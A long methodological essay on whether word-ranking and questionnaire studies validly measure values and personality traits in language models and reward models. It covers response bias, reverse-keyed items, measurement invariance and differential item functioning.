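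The concept claim requires a more specific cause. On the causal account of validity, a word list measures a leaning towards communion only if differences in that leaning cause the differences in rank. Swapping Gemma for Llama changes the weight on communal content and on pleasant words, the stock answers, and the treatment of plurals together. The experiment therefore shows that something in the base model affects the words' ranks, but not whether it is a general factor of agency or communion.

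### The authority-word check

In one experiment, Christian and colleagues deliberately changed a value in a model to test which formula for the implicit reward would best detect a known change. They trained a version of Gemma 2 2B to favor authority, using 36 questions they wrote and paired with ten answers each from the authority list of the *Moral Foundations Dictionary*: "respect", "authority", "tradition", "honor", "obedience", "permission", "hierarchy", "leadership", "duty" and "compliance". After 50 passes through these 360 pairs, the model answered each of nine new questions with one of the ten words.

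The researchers then compared the altered model with the original using eight candidate formulas. Four ranked all ten words at the top when the chat formatting matched the training format. When the formatting did not match, the mixture-weighted score tied for best, and the researchers chose it because swapping the two models reverses its ranking.

This shows that the score can detect words whose probability has gone up. To show that it also detects authority as a concept, authority words absent from the training would have to rise compared with untrained words from other lists. The appendix doesn't report that comparison. It gives the average score for each of the dictionary's ten lists and states that only the average for authority virtues differs from zero. But that average includes the ten trained words, which could raise it above zero on their own. If ten words on a list of 100 scored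 0.3 and the rest scored zero, the average would be 0.03.

The weighted score would probably have missed such a spread had it happened. Suppose the probability of an untrained word like "discipline" rises a hundredfold, from one in ten million to one in 100,000. Its weighted score is about 0.00002, while a trained word that goes from 0.0001 to 0.1 scores 0.35. The raw log ratios, 4.6 and 6.9, are much closer together. The weighting that removes junk tokens therefore also removes the evidence that would separate a change of concept from a change of vocabulary. Since the ten words take probability away from all the others, the fairest test would be whether untrained authority words lose less probability than other words do.

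There is some reason to expect they wouldn't. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same six language models on the same data, then tested them on paraphrased and translated responses. The ordinary models usually did better. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal state, so the scores of responses with similar internal states tend to rise and fall together. An implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens, and their analysis shows that raising it for one response can leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for another response with the same meaning.

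This is mildly encouraging for the training runs, which used ordinary reward models. If those models had learned from preference data to favour communal responses, the effect would be more likely to spread to synonyms. It also suggests that the base models' "Freedom" and "Love" scores are weaker evidence about concepts.

### The same question asked about a bad cake

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied base-model effects without a word list. It used a task from politeness research in which someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thinks of it. The speaker's real opinion is between one and five stars, and the speaker chooses one of eight remarks. People who want to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake tend to choose an indirect remark, like "not amazing".

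The cognitive model behind the task assumes that speakers choose a remark *u* according to its total usefulness:

$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The first term is how well the remark conveys the speaker's real opinion, the second is how good it makes the listener feel, and the third is how well it makes the speaker come across as they want to, such as honest or considerate. The researchers estimated the weight of each term from a language model's choices.

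The experiments used Qwen and Llama models, two preference datasets and two training methods, for eight combinations in all. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The dataset that emphasized harmlessness led to a higher weight on the listener's feelings. But the Qwen and Llama models did not converge, and Qwen kept a higher weight than Llama on conveying the real opinion. In the Skywork runs, the ranks also moved early and then settled some distance apart.

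The direction of the difference is harder to reconcile across the two studies. Murthy and colleagues found that Qwen generally ended up with a slightly lower weight on the listener's feelings than Llama, while Christian and colleagues found that the Qwen-based reward model was much more communal than the Llama-based one. If "communion" named a general concern for other people that models inherit from their base model, Qwen should have put more weight on the listener's feelings than Llama did.

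This is far from a refutation, because the two studies used different sizes of Qwen and Llama, one tested language models and the other reward models, and a communal person may well tell a friend the truth. Half of the training runs in the politeness study used ArmoRM, a reward model built from Llama. Prompts also matter a great deal. *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025) reports that asking commercial models to be kind or informative shifted their weights more than the same goals shifted people's.

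The reward models from the Skywork runs are public, so it would be easy to compare them directly by having each score the eight remarks about the one-star cake. If the word lists measure communion, the Qwen-based and Gemma-based models should favour the kind remarks over the blunt ones by a wider margin, relative to their other preferences, than the Llama-based model does.

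## Response bias in questionnaires and in reward-model scores

A language model that favours one end of the response scale regardless of the question can answer a personality questionnaire so consistently that its score looks like a trait. This tendency is called response bias. Psychologists detect it by asking about the same trait in opposite ways, and the "greatest thing" and "worst thing" prompts allow a similar check on reward models.

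### Reliable scores from simulated people

The best evidence in favour of giving human questionnaires to language models comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), which tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The first version appeared in July 2023, but the newest models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, date from 2024. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

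Reliability and validity statistics need many respondents, and a language model counts as only one, so the researchers simulated 1,250 respondents per model. Before each item, they gave the model one of 50 short self-descriptions, about things like remodelling homes or a favourite holiday, and told it to answer in a way that matched the description. They combined these descriptions with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the response options. Each simulated respondent answered a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits (the IPIP-NEO), a 44-item questionnaire on the same traits, and 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity.

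The larger instruction-tuned models produced results much like good human data. For both GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90, about 0.5 higher than the correlation between scores for different traits. Simulated respondents with high agreeableness scores had low aggression scores, as people do. Models without instruction tuning failed these checks, and in the three Llama 2 base models, scores on the two questionnaires were essentially uncorrelated.

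These correlations describe differences between simulated people, all played by GPT-4o. They show that the model can keep a character consistent across hundreds of separate questions, but not that it has a personality of its own. Most of the supporting evidence comes from other questionnaires, although the study also included a writing task. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García warns that a chatbot may describe itself as agreeable and still behave aggressively.

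Reward models score "love" and "freedom" without being given a character to play. The claim about Llama and Gemma concerns differences between models in their ordinary state, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff reported on such differences in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (June 2026). They gave 29 instruments to 56 instruction-tuned models and treated each model as one respondent. Five instruments were the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO, and the other 24 measured attitudes to risk, using questionnaires and choices between gambles. For comparison, they used answers from 20,993 people to the personality questionnaire and from 1,507 people to the risk measures.

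The method relies on reverse-keyed items, for which a high answer indicates a low level of the trait. Neuroticism, roughly a tendency to worry and get upset, has forward items such as "I worry about things" and reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who favors high numbers regardless of the item agrees with both.

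Suppose the answers run from 1 to 5, and count each one from the midpoint, 3. Let *t* be the respondent's trait level and *b* the response bias. Apart from noise, the average forward answer *F* and the average reverse-keyed answer *R* are

$$F = t + b, \qquad R = -t + b$$

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

$$\hat t = \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{F + R}{2}$$

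Someone who averages 4.5 on the forward items and 2.5 on the reverse-keyed items has *F* = 1.5 and *R* = −0.5, so the estimated trait is 1 and the estimated bias is 0.5.

The same equations can show what makes respondents differ from one another. If trait and bias are independent, with variances σ²ₜ and σ²_b, the trait pushes *F* and *R* apart and the bias moves them together. The correlation between *F* and *R* across respondents is then

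$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_t^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_t^2}$$

and rearranging gives the share of the differences that comes from bias:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism, the correlation among people was −0.82, so bias accounts for (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9%, of the differences between them. Among the 56 models, the correlation was +0.68, so bias accounts for (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84%, of the differences. Models that agreed more than others with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool".

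The other four traits gave similar results. Across all five, the share was between 9% and 16% in people and between 81% and 90% in models. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but leaving them out only lowers the models' range to roughly 78% to 87%.

### How far the result reaches

A share of 84% could mean that the biases are large or that the models hardly differ in the trait. If every developer trained its models to sound equally calm, even small biases would account for most of the remaining differences.

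The biases were also large in absolute terms, at least in the open-weight models. On an index that averages the size of the bias over several instruments, open-weight models scored 0.48, proprietary ones 0.23 and the average person 0.09. The last figure somewhat understates individual bias, because some people prefer high numbers and others low ones, and these preferences cancel in the average. On the personality questionnaire, the proprietary models were about as biased as the median individual on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

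More capable models were less biased, but the evidence is thin. Among the 46 open-weight models (1 to 70 billion parameters), larger ones had slightly smaller biases, but none of the correlations (−0.14 to −0.25) was statistically significant. Meyer and colleagues consider the ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, too few for separate statistical tests. The headline percentages therefore mostly describe open-weight models of modest size, which are also the starting point for reward models such as those in the word-ranking studies.

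Each model's bias is also stable, especially within one questionnaire. Some models favour high numbers and others low ones, so a trained habit of agreeing with the user doesn't explain the bias, and its cause is unknown. In a sense, the questionnaires do measure a lasting difference between models, but it is a difference in response bias rather than neuroticism.

Meyer and colleagues list several limits. They tested models only in their default state, without personas, and took each model's single most likely answer. They included no base models and covered only personality and risk. Their equations have no term for a tendency to choose extreme or middle answers. They also leave open whether language models lack stable dispositions or whether items like "I like to go to parties" are the wrong way to detect them. The title's "measurement artifact" fairly describes these questionnaire profiles,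 but the study doesn't establish what other measures might show.

### Why consistent answers can mislead

Researchers usually check a questionnaire by asking whether its items correlate with one another. Before doing so they recode the reverse-keyed items, so that a high number always means more of the trait. After recoding, two items with the same keying share both the trait and the bias. Two items with opposite keying share the trait, but the bias now pushes them apart. If a fraction *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the average covariance between items in a long questionnaire is roughly

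$$\sigma_t^2 + (1 - 2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

With no reverse-keyed items, bias counts in full and is indistinguishable from a trait. With half the items reversed, it drops out.

The results for language models follow this pattern closely. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated −0.95 with the average correlation between items. That average was 0.61 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, which most researchers would take as a sign of a coherent trait, and about zero on balanced instruments. In people the correlation was much weaker, at −0.41. Meyer and colleagues repeated the test under ten prompting conditions, some of which reversed the order of the response options, and the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95.

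They want researchers to re-examine earlier reports of reliable scores, including those by Serapio-García and colleagues. The criticism seems to apply less to that work than to the other reports. Between 40% and 60% of the items on each IPIP-NEO scale are reverse-keyed, so bias alone could not have produced the reliabilities in the mid to high 0.90s that Serapio-García and colleagues found for the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM. The two studies are compatible if the characters a model plays differ in their traits, while models in their default state differ mostly in response bias.

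A list of communion words is like a questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items, because every word on it counts towards communion. If the scores for "friends", "family" and "belonging" rise and fall together across reward models, the cause could be a leaning towards communion or anything else that shifts all three scores in the same direction.

### Models that know the scoring rules

A questionnaire can measure a trait only if respondents answer forward and reverse-keyed items in opposite ways, but a respondent who knows how the questionnaire works can do this without having the trait. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 language models' knowledge of four standard questionnaires on personality, values, moral foundations and dark traits such as narcissism.

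| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity to the real wording) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a plain definition of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 39% | 79% | No clear baseline |
| Give the score for each response option (average error in points) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Choose the answer that gives a requested score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

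The bottom two rows are the most worrying. GPT-5 was almost perfect on the scoring rules, including which items are reverse-keyed, and could produce nearly any score on request. But on the top row, the average model did no better than someone who wrote out a definition of the trait, so there is little sign that most models have memorized the items word for word. The models also usually identified the trait an item measures, but this is weak evidence of memorization, because anyone who knows English can guess that "talkative" relates to extraversion.

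Han and colleagues did not show that models use this knowledge without being asked, and the large biases in the 56-model study suggest that many don't. But familiarity may partly explain why biases in that study were smaller on personality measures (0.30) than on risk measures (0.51). Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data contain more about personality questionnaires, and how people answer them, than about risk measures.

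The ten released reward models probably don't have this problem, since they date from 2024 and Christian and colleagues published the word-ranking method in 2025. The dictionaries may have been in their training data, but the models could hardly have learned what a ranking of those words would later be used to show.

### Profiles that repeat

Shao, Tao and colleagues reported more favourable results in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (September 2026). They gave seven questionnaires with 157 items to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model answered every item five times in Chinese and five times in English.

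The profiles were highly repeatable. A classifier trained on all but one run could tell which of the nine models had produced the answers in the remaining run 81% to 83% of the time, against 11% by chance. It was still right up to 78% of the time when the researchers trained it on answers in one language and tested it on answers in the other.

A stable response bias, such as consistently answering 4, would also make a model easy to recognize. Shao and colleagues follow standard practice by recoding the reverse-keyed items before averaging, but the averages don't show how much of each profile is bias. They describe the profiles as behavioural signatures and reject the idea that the scores reveal human-like personalities. Their result is good evidence that models differ in their questionnaire answers, which is comparable to the claim that reward models differ on a word list.

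Models would not or could not give a valid answer to 13.3% of items, even after up to five attempts. The rate ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Items on extraversion and emotional stability went unanswered most often, while models nearly always answered items on dominance and on harming others. The true rate of reluctance is higher, because a model that refused four times and then gave a number counts as having answered.

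A reward model can't leave an item blank. It returns a number for "family", a fragment of code or a nonsensical question, so its scores don't indicate when an item doesn't apply.

### "Best" and "worst" as opposite keys

No published study seems to have run a forward–reverse test on reward models. The adaptation below is original; neither Meyer and colleagues nor Christian and colleagues propose it. It treats a positive prompt ("the greatest thing ever") and a negative one ("the worst thing ever") as opposite keys. A reward model that favours caring should rank "compassion" high for the positive prompt and low for the negative one.

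Take one list of words. Let *D*⁺ be how many places higher the Gemma-based models rank the list than the Llama-based ones do on positive prompts, and let *D*⁻ be the same difference on negative prompts. A difference in leaning, *L*, changes sign with the prompt, while a difference in bias, *B*, doesn't:

$$L = \frac{D^+ - D^-}{2}, \qquad B = \frac{D^+ + D^-}{2}$$

Here are two invented cases:

| | *D*⁺ | *D*⁻ | Leaning | Bias |
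|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | +12 | −8 | (12 + 8)/2 = 10 | (12 − 8)/2 = 2 |
| Second list | +9 | +7 | (9 − 7)/2 = 1 | (9 + 7)/2 = 8 |

On positive prompts alone, both lists would suggest that the Gemma-based models hold the value more strongly. The negative prompts support that conclusion only for the first list, because the Gemma-based models rank the second list higher whether the prompt is positive or negative.

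Unlike in a questionnaire, a general tendency to give high scores can't bias the results here, because the study used ranks. The model may still tend to rank these particular words high under any prompt, for instance because they are more common, split into fewer tokens, or resemble answers that won comparisons in the preference data. The measured leaning also includes an effect of the words' pleasantness, which changes sign with the prompt too.

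### Care reverses, authority does not

Agency and communion pass this test because the contrast between the two families reversed on negative prompts. Christian and colleagues also ran the five moral-foundation lists through the same 54 prompts, and the results were more mixed.

| Word list | Family that ranks it higher as "the greatest thing" | Family that ranks it higher as "the worst thing" | Larger component |
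|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Gemma | Llama | Leaning |
| Authority | Llama | Llama | Bias |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma | Bias |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma | Bias |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference | Unclear |

The last column follows from the directions alone. Since *D*⁺ = *L* + *B* and *D*⁻ = *B* − *L*, multiplying them gives

$$D^+ D^- = B^2 - L^2$$

The leaning is larger than the bias if the two differences have opposite signs, and smaller if they have the same sign. There can still be a leaning when the signs match. For example, differences of +9 and +1 give a leaning of 4 and a bias of 5.

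The Llama-based models rank authority words such as "obedience" and "tradition" higher than the Gemma-based models do, both as the greatest thing in the world and as the worst. A model that valued authority more should rank obedience lower as the worst thing. The families clearly differ in how they rank these words, but this difference doesn't show that Llama-based reward models value authority more. The same applies to Gemma-based models and the words for loyalty and sanctity.

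Christian and colleagues call the results for negative prompts "less clear cut" and reasonably build the rest of their paper on agency and communion. But they later write that all five moral dimensions show similar biases. If they mean value biases, the claim is too strong for three of the five.

The care result gives some support to the claim that the families differ on a concept, because care overlaps with communion and its contrast reverses in the same way, even though it comes from a different dictionary with different authors. The loyalty result is evidence against a broad version of that claim. Communion is supposed to include belonging as well as affection, and loyalty to a group is a large part of belonging, so if Gemma-based models leaned towards communion as a whole, the loyalty contrast should probably have reversed too.

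The fairness rankings are a problem for the trait claim. In people's self-ratings, fairness is part of communion, so a reward-model family that ranks communion words higher should also rank fairness words higher. Instead, the family that ranked communion words higher on positive prompts ranked fairness words lower. This isn't decisive, because a high rank for care words leaves less room at the top of the same list for fairness words.

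### Where the comparison with keying breaks down

A reward model's scores on a "worst" prompt are not the exact reverse of its scores on a "best" prompt. When Christian and colleagues plotted every token's score on the "best thing" prompt against its score on the "worst thing" prompt, the points did not fall along a single downward line. Many tokens scored badly on both prompts, and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both.

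One possible reason is that people label preference data by choosing the better of two responses, never the worse. Christian and colleagues suggest that this could make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers.

Suppose a leaning has its full effect on positive prompts but only a fraction *λ* of it on negative ones, so that *D*⁺ = *L* + *B* and *D*⁻ = −*λL* + *B*. With a true leaning of 10, no bias and *λ* = 0.2, the differences are +10 and −2, and the test gives a leaning of 6 and a bias of 4. Imperfect opposites can make a pure leaning look partly like bias, but as long as *λ* is not negative, they can't give it two differences with the same sign. The results for authority, loyalty and sanctity therefore need another explanation, the simplest being a tendency to favour the words themselves.

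A reversal may reflect only word association. In ordinary English, "compassion" often follows phrases like "the greatest thing" and seldom follows "the worst thing". A network that had learned only this pattern would reverse its ranking when the prompt changed. The agency and communion contrast reverses even in the pretrained base models. A reversal therefore rules out a fixed bias toward certain words, but not a difference between model families in which words they associate with praise and blame.

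Adding true reverse-keyed words would make the test stricter. The "vice" words in the *Moral Foundations Dictionary*, which Christian and colleagues left out to keep the analysis manageable, could serve this purpose. For care, these would be words for harming people. Let *V* be the difference between the families on the virtue words and *W* the difference on the vice words, each under both kinds of prompt. The leaning is then

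$$L = \frac{V^+ - V^- - W^+ + W^-}{4}$$

This would show whether a model family that ranks "compassion" unusually high as the greatest thing also ranks "cruelty" unusually high as the worst. A general sensitivity to pleasant and unpleasant words would produce the same pattern, so the researcher would still have to compare the care words with equally pleasant and unpleasant words unrelated to care.

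Testing more reward models would also help. Meyer and colleagues calculate their percentages from a correlation across respondents. The same calculation would work for reward models, with each model's rank for the care words on positive and negative prompts replacing *F* and *R*, but ten models are too few. If the correlation were −0.6, the estimated share of bias would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 52%. With 56 models, the interval would run from about 13% to 30%.

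## Testing measurement invariance and differential item functioning

Two reward models could lean equally towards agency and still score "freedom" differently, for example because one base model's training text contained more political speeches. Someone comparing their word scores would then wrongly conclude that the models differ in agency. Psychologists face the same risk when they compare men with women or one country with another, so they check whether their questionnaires have measurement invariance.

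### Meredith's definition

The psychometrician William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993. Write *X* for the answers to the items, *ξ* for the latent variable, *g* for the respondent's group and *F* for the distribution of answers. The test is measurement invariant if

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every level *y* and every group *g*. Once we know how communal someone is, knowing their nationality doesn't help us predict their answers. The groups may still differ in communion. Germans could be more communal than Poles on average, as long as a German and a Pole who are equally communal tend to answer alike.

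In their position paper, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) describe invariance as necessary for valid comparisons between populations. It isn't sufficient, because a word list that measured pleasantness equally well in both families of reward model would also pass an invariance test.

To test for invariance, researchers usually take the factor model introduced earlier and give each group its own parameters:

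$$x_{i} = \nu_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\xi + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

Here *λ* is again the loading, and *ν* is the item's baseline, or intercept. For a reward model, *x* is the score for one word, and the intercept covers everything that raises or lowers that score regardless of the model's leaning, such as the word's use in stock phrases.

Let *κ* be a family's average leaning. The average gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based models on word *i* is then

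$$\bar x_{iL} - \bar x_{iG} = (\nu_{iL} - \nu_{iG}) + \lambda_{iL}\,\kappa_L - \lambda_{iG}\,\kappa_G$$

If both families have the same intercepts and loadings, the expected gap between them on word *i* reduces to *λᵢ*(*κ_L* − *κ_G*). Every gap then comes from the difference in their average leanings, and words with higher loadings show larger gaps. If the intercepts differ, a gap can appear even when the two families have the same average leaning.

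### Four levels of invariance

Researchers test for invariance in steps, and each step adds a requirement to the ones before it.

| Level | What the groups must share | What a researcher can then compare | How reward models could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Only the general structure | "Freedom" goes with "success" in one family and with "peace" in the other |
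| Metric | Loadings | How the construct relates to other things | "Success" tracks the leaning closely in one family and hardly at all in the other |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average levels of the construct | One family scores "freedom" higher at every level of agency |
| Strict | Error variances | Averages and spreads of the observed scores | Scores for "skills" are much noisier in one family |

Christian and colleagues compare the average positions of two families, so their result can be interpreted as a difference in agency or communion only if at least scalar invariance holds.

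Human groups often don't reach that level. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) found that loadings were generally comparable across racial groups, but the thresholds between answer options, which play the role of intercepts, differed systematically. A researcher could still ask whether authoritarianism goes with the same opinions in each group, but directly comparing the groups' averages would be misleading. One remedy is partial invariance, in which the researcher estimates separate parameters for the items that differ between groups and holds the others equal.

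### Multi-group factor analysis and its cut-offs

In multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher fits the same factor structure to both groups at once, first letting each group have its own loadings and intercepts. The researcher then refits the model with the loadings held equal across the groups, then the intercepts as well, and finally the error variances. Each constraint worsens the fit, and if one worsens it a lot, the groups probably differ in the parameters it holds equal.

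The initial model has to fit each group reasonably well. Hu and Bentler's widely used cut-offs are a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.95 and a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), a measure of misfit, of at most 0.06. At the later steps, researchers commonly reject invariance if the CFI falls by more than 0.01.

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tested all four levels of invariance between men and women simulated by a language model. The CFI was 0.954 for the configural model, 0.953 with equal loadings, 0.932 with equal intercepts and 0.931 with equal error variances. By the 0.01 rule, the simulated men and women share loadings but not intercepts. The small drop at the last step doesn't establish invariance at that level, because the model still includes the equal-intercept constraint that had already failed.

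Researchers disagree on the cut-offs. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) allows the CFI to change by up to 0.02 when the loadings are constrained to be equal, while *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy* (2025) allows only 0.01, so a fall of 0.015 would pass only in the first study.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that Welzel considers strict invariance too restrictive for comparing countries, while Meuleman and colleagues disagree. The benchmark uses the index of "emancipative values" that Welzel created. Sokolov found that this index is not invariant across countries and that only its part on pro-choice attitudes is equivalent.

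Welzel's position is reasonable for prediction, because a country's average can predict its laws or birth rate even if some items work differently there. It is much less persuasive for identifying what differs. If a Llama-based model's high agency average comes entirely from the intercept of "freedom", it is wrong to say that the model leans towards agency, even if the average predicts something else well.

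### Matching before comparing

Factor analysis tests a whole set of items, while differential item functioning (DIF) concerns a single item. An item has DIF if respondents from different groups answer it differently even when they match on the construct. For example, a question about cricket scores in a maths test has DIF if English pupils do better on it than American pupils who are equally good at maths.

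Researchers can't observe the construct directly, so they match respondents on their answers to other items, called anchors. If the anchors themselves have DIF, the matching will be wrong.

DIF is uniform if the gap between matched respondents is the same at every level of the construct, and non-uniform if it changes. For example, each extra point of agency might raise the score for "freedom" by 1.5 in Llama-based models and by 0.5 in Gemma-based ones. If the two families score "freedom" equally at average agency, Llama-based models will score it a point higher than Gemma-based ones when both are one point above average, and a point lower when both are one point below. The average gap could be zero even though the score relates differently to agency in the two families.

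The Mantel–Haenszel method handles items with two possible answers, such as right and wrong. The researcher sorts respondents into levels by their anchor scores and makes a small table for each level *k*. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of right and wrong answers in one group, *c* and *d* the same numbers in the other, and *n* the total. The pooled odds ratio is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k / n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k / n_k}$$

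A value near 1 means that matched respondents have about the same odds of answering correctly. The method detects uniform DIF well but can miss non-uniform DIF, because opposite gaps at different levels cancel out.

Reward scores are continuous, so linear regression suits them better. For one word, with *z* the score from model *m*,

$$z_{m} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M_m + \beta_2 G_m + \beta_3 M_m G_m + e_m$$

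Here *M* is the model's leaning according to the anchors, and *G* is 1 for a Llama-based model and 0 for a Gemma-based one. If *β₃* is zero, *β₂* is the uniform DIF; otherwise, the DIF is non-uniform. A researcher could still use Mantel–Haenszel by recording only whether a model scores "freedom" above a neutral word, such as "furniture", under the same prompt. That avoids putting different models' scores on a common scale, but it discards the size of the difference between the two words' scores.

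The groups must not be defined by the construct itself. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) used logistic regression for right-or-wrong answers to look for DIF in exam questions. It matched students on ability but also split them into two groups at the median ability. For one question, the estimated shift in log-odds was 76.61, which would multiply the odds of a correct answer by a number with 34 digits. The estimation probably failed, so the result is little evidence of whether the question was fair. The equivalent mistake with reward models would be to group them as "agentic" or "communal" by their top answers and then test agency words for DIF.

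### One word that carries the average

Suppose researchers put the scores from several reward models on a common scale, and the Llama-based models score four agency words higher than the Gemma-based models do. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Word | Llama average minus Gemma average | After subtracting the mean gap for all four words (0.6) | After subtracting the mean gap for the other three words (0.13) |
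|---|---|---|---|
| "freedom" | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.87 |
| "success" | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.07 |
| "skills" | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.03 |
| "ability" | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.03 |

Most of the apparent difference in agency comes from the single word "freedom". Removing it reduces the mean gap from 0.6 to 0.13.

In the third column, the anchors include "freedom", which raises the estimated difference in agency so much that the other three words appear to favour Gemma-based models. In the last column, where only "success", "skills" and "ability" serve as anchors, those three words look normal and "freedom" stands out. Researchers therefore often remove a suspicious item from the anchors and repeat the analysis.

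If the two families had equal intercepts and loadings, a real difference in agency would produce gaps proportional to the loadings. To explain these gaps, "freedom" would need a loading ten times that of "success" and twenty times that of "skills". That seems unlikely, since the related adjective "independent" had the weakest loading of the agency adjectives that people rated. A difference in the intercept for "freedom" is a simpler explanation.

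The choice of anchors still involves an assumption. Someone could use "freedom" as the only anchor and conclude that the families differ in agency by 2.0 and that the other three words understate the difference. Researchers can't rule this out from the four gaps alone. If they trust three words over one, they are assuming that most of the list works properly, and they need further evidence to support that assumption, such as how the models score full responses about ambition and skill.

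The median of the four gaps is 0.15, close to the figure without "freedom". The median ranks in the ten-model study similarly limit the influence of a single word with DIF. Top-ten lists don't, because "freedom" could appear among one family's highest-scoring words while "skills" appeared in neither family's list. Medians don't help if half the list has DIF in the same direction, as could happen if one family scored all plural nouns lower.

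"Freedom" may still belong on the list even if it stands out. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 school-test items, then identified the words that influenced the predictions. Many of these words came from minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. If "freedom" stands out because the families differ in how they score autonomy, a minor part of agency, researchers should report that difference separately from the rest.

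### Factor structure in language models

Most of the evidence on language models concerns configural invariance, and most of it is negative. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. They collected 100 completed questionnaires per model in each of several settings. In some settings they put a short persona before the questions, and in another they fixed the answer to the first question. Without a persona or a fixed first answer, the answers varied too little for factor analysis.

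In people, the items form five clear blocks, one for each trait, but they did not in any of the language models. The table gives the CFI for three versions of the human model, using the runs with personas in which each language model had its earlier answers in context.

| Respondents | One factor per trait | Three facets per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
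| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

The 0.71 for people comes from a different Big Five questionnaire. The fit in people doesn't reach 0.95 either, so a low CFI alone can't show that a questionnaire works only in people. The middle column is more informative, because adding facets improved the fit in people and made it much worse in GPT-4. Adding another factor for general agreement brought the fit in people to acceptable or nearly acceptable levels, but the calculation found no solution for any of the language models.

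Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for people, so a researcher who checked only reliability might have thought the questionnaire suited GPT-4 better than people. The researchers could not go on to multi-group analysis because no language model's answers fitted the human model well.

The 2026 position paper gives a worked example with the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance. None of the item's five loadings in GPT-4 reached 0.30, the usual minimum for saying that an item measures a factor.

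This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The loadings are standardized, so they also depend on how much the respondents vary. Suppose that GPT-4 had the same underlying loading and the same noise as people, but its runs had only a fraction *v* of the human variance in open-mindedness. Treating everything else as noise, the standardized loading would be

$$\frac{0.6\sqrt{v}}{\sqrt{0.36\,v + 0.64}}$$

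which equals 0.25 when *v* is about 0.12. Since 100 runs of one model probably vary much less than 470 people do, the low loading could arise even with metric invariance. The researchers also had to leave out 18 items because every run gave the same answer. The example does show that nobody can validate the questionnaire with respondents like these.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, found similar results with another questionnaire. They gave the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality traits, to 365 people in Britain and about 400 times each to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The six-trait model fitted the human answers only moderately well, with a CFI of 0.75. Fitting the model to GPT-3.5's answers produced impossible correlations above 1, and fitting it to GPT-4's gave no solution. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to some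 items never varied.

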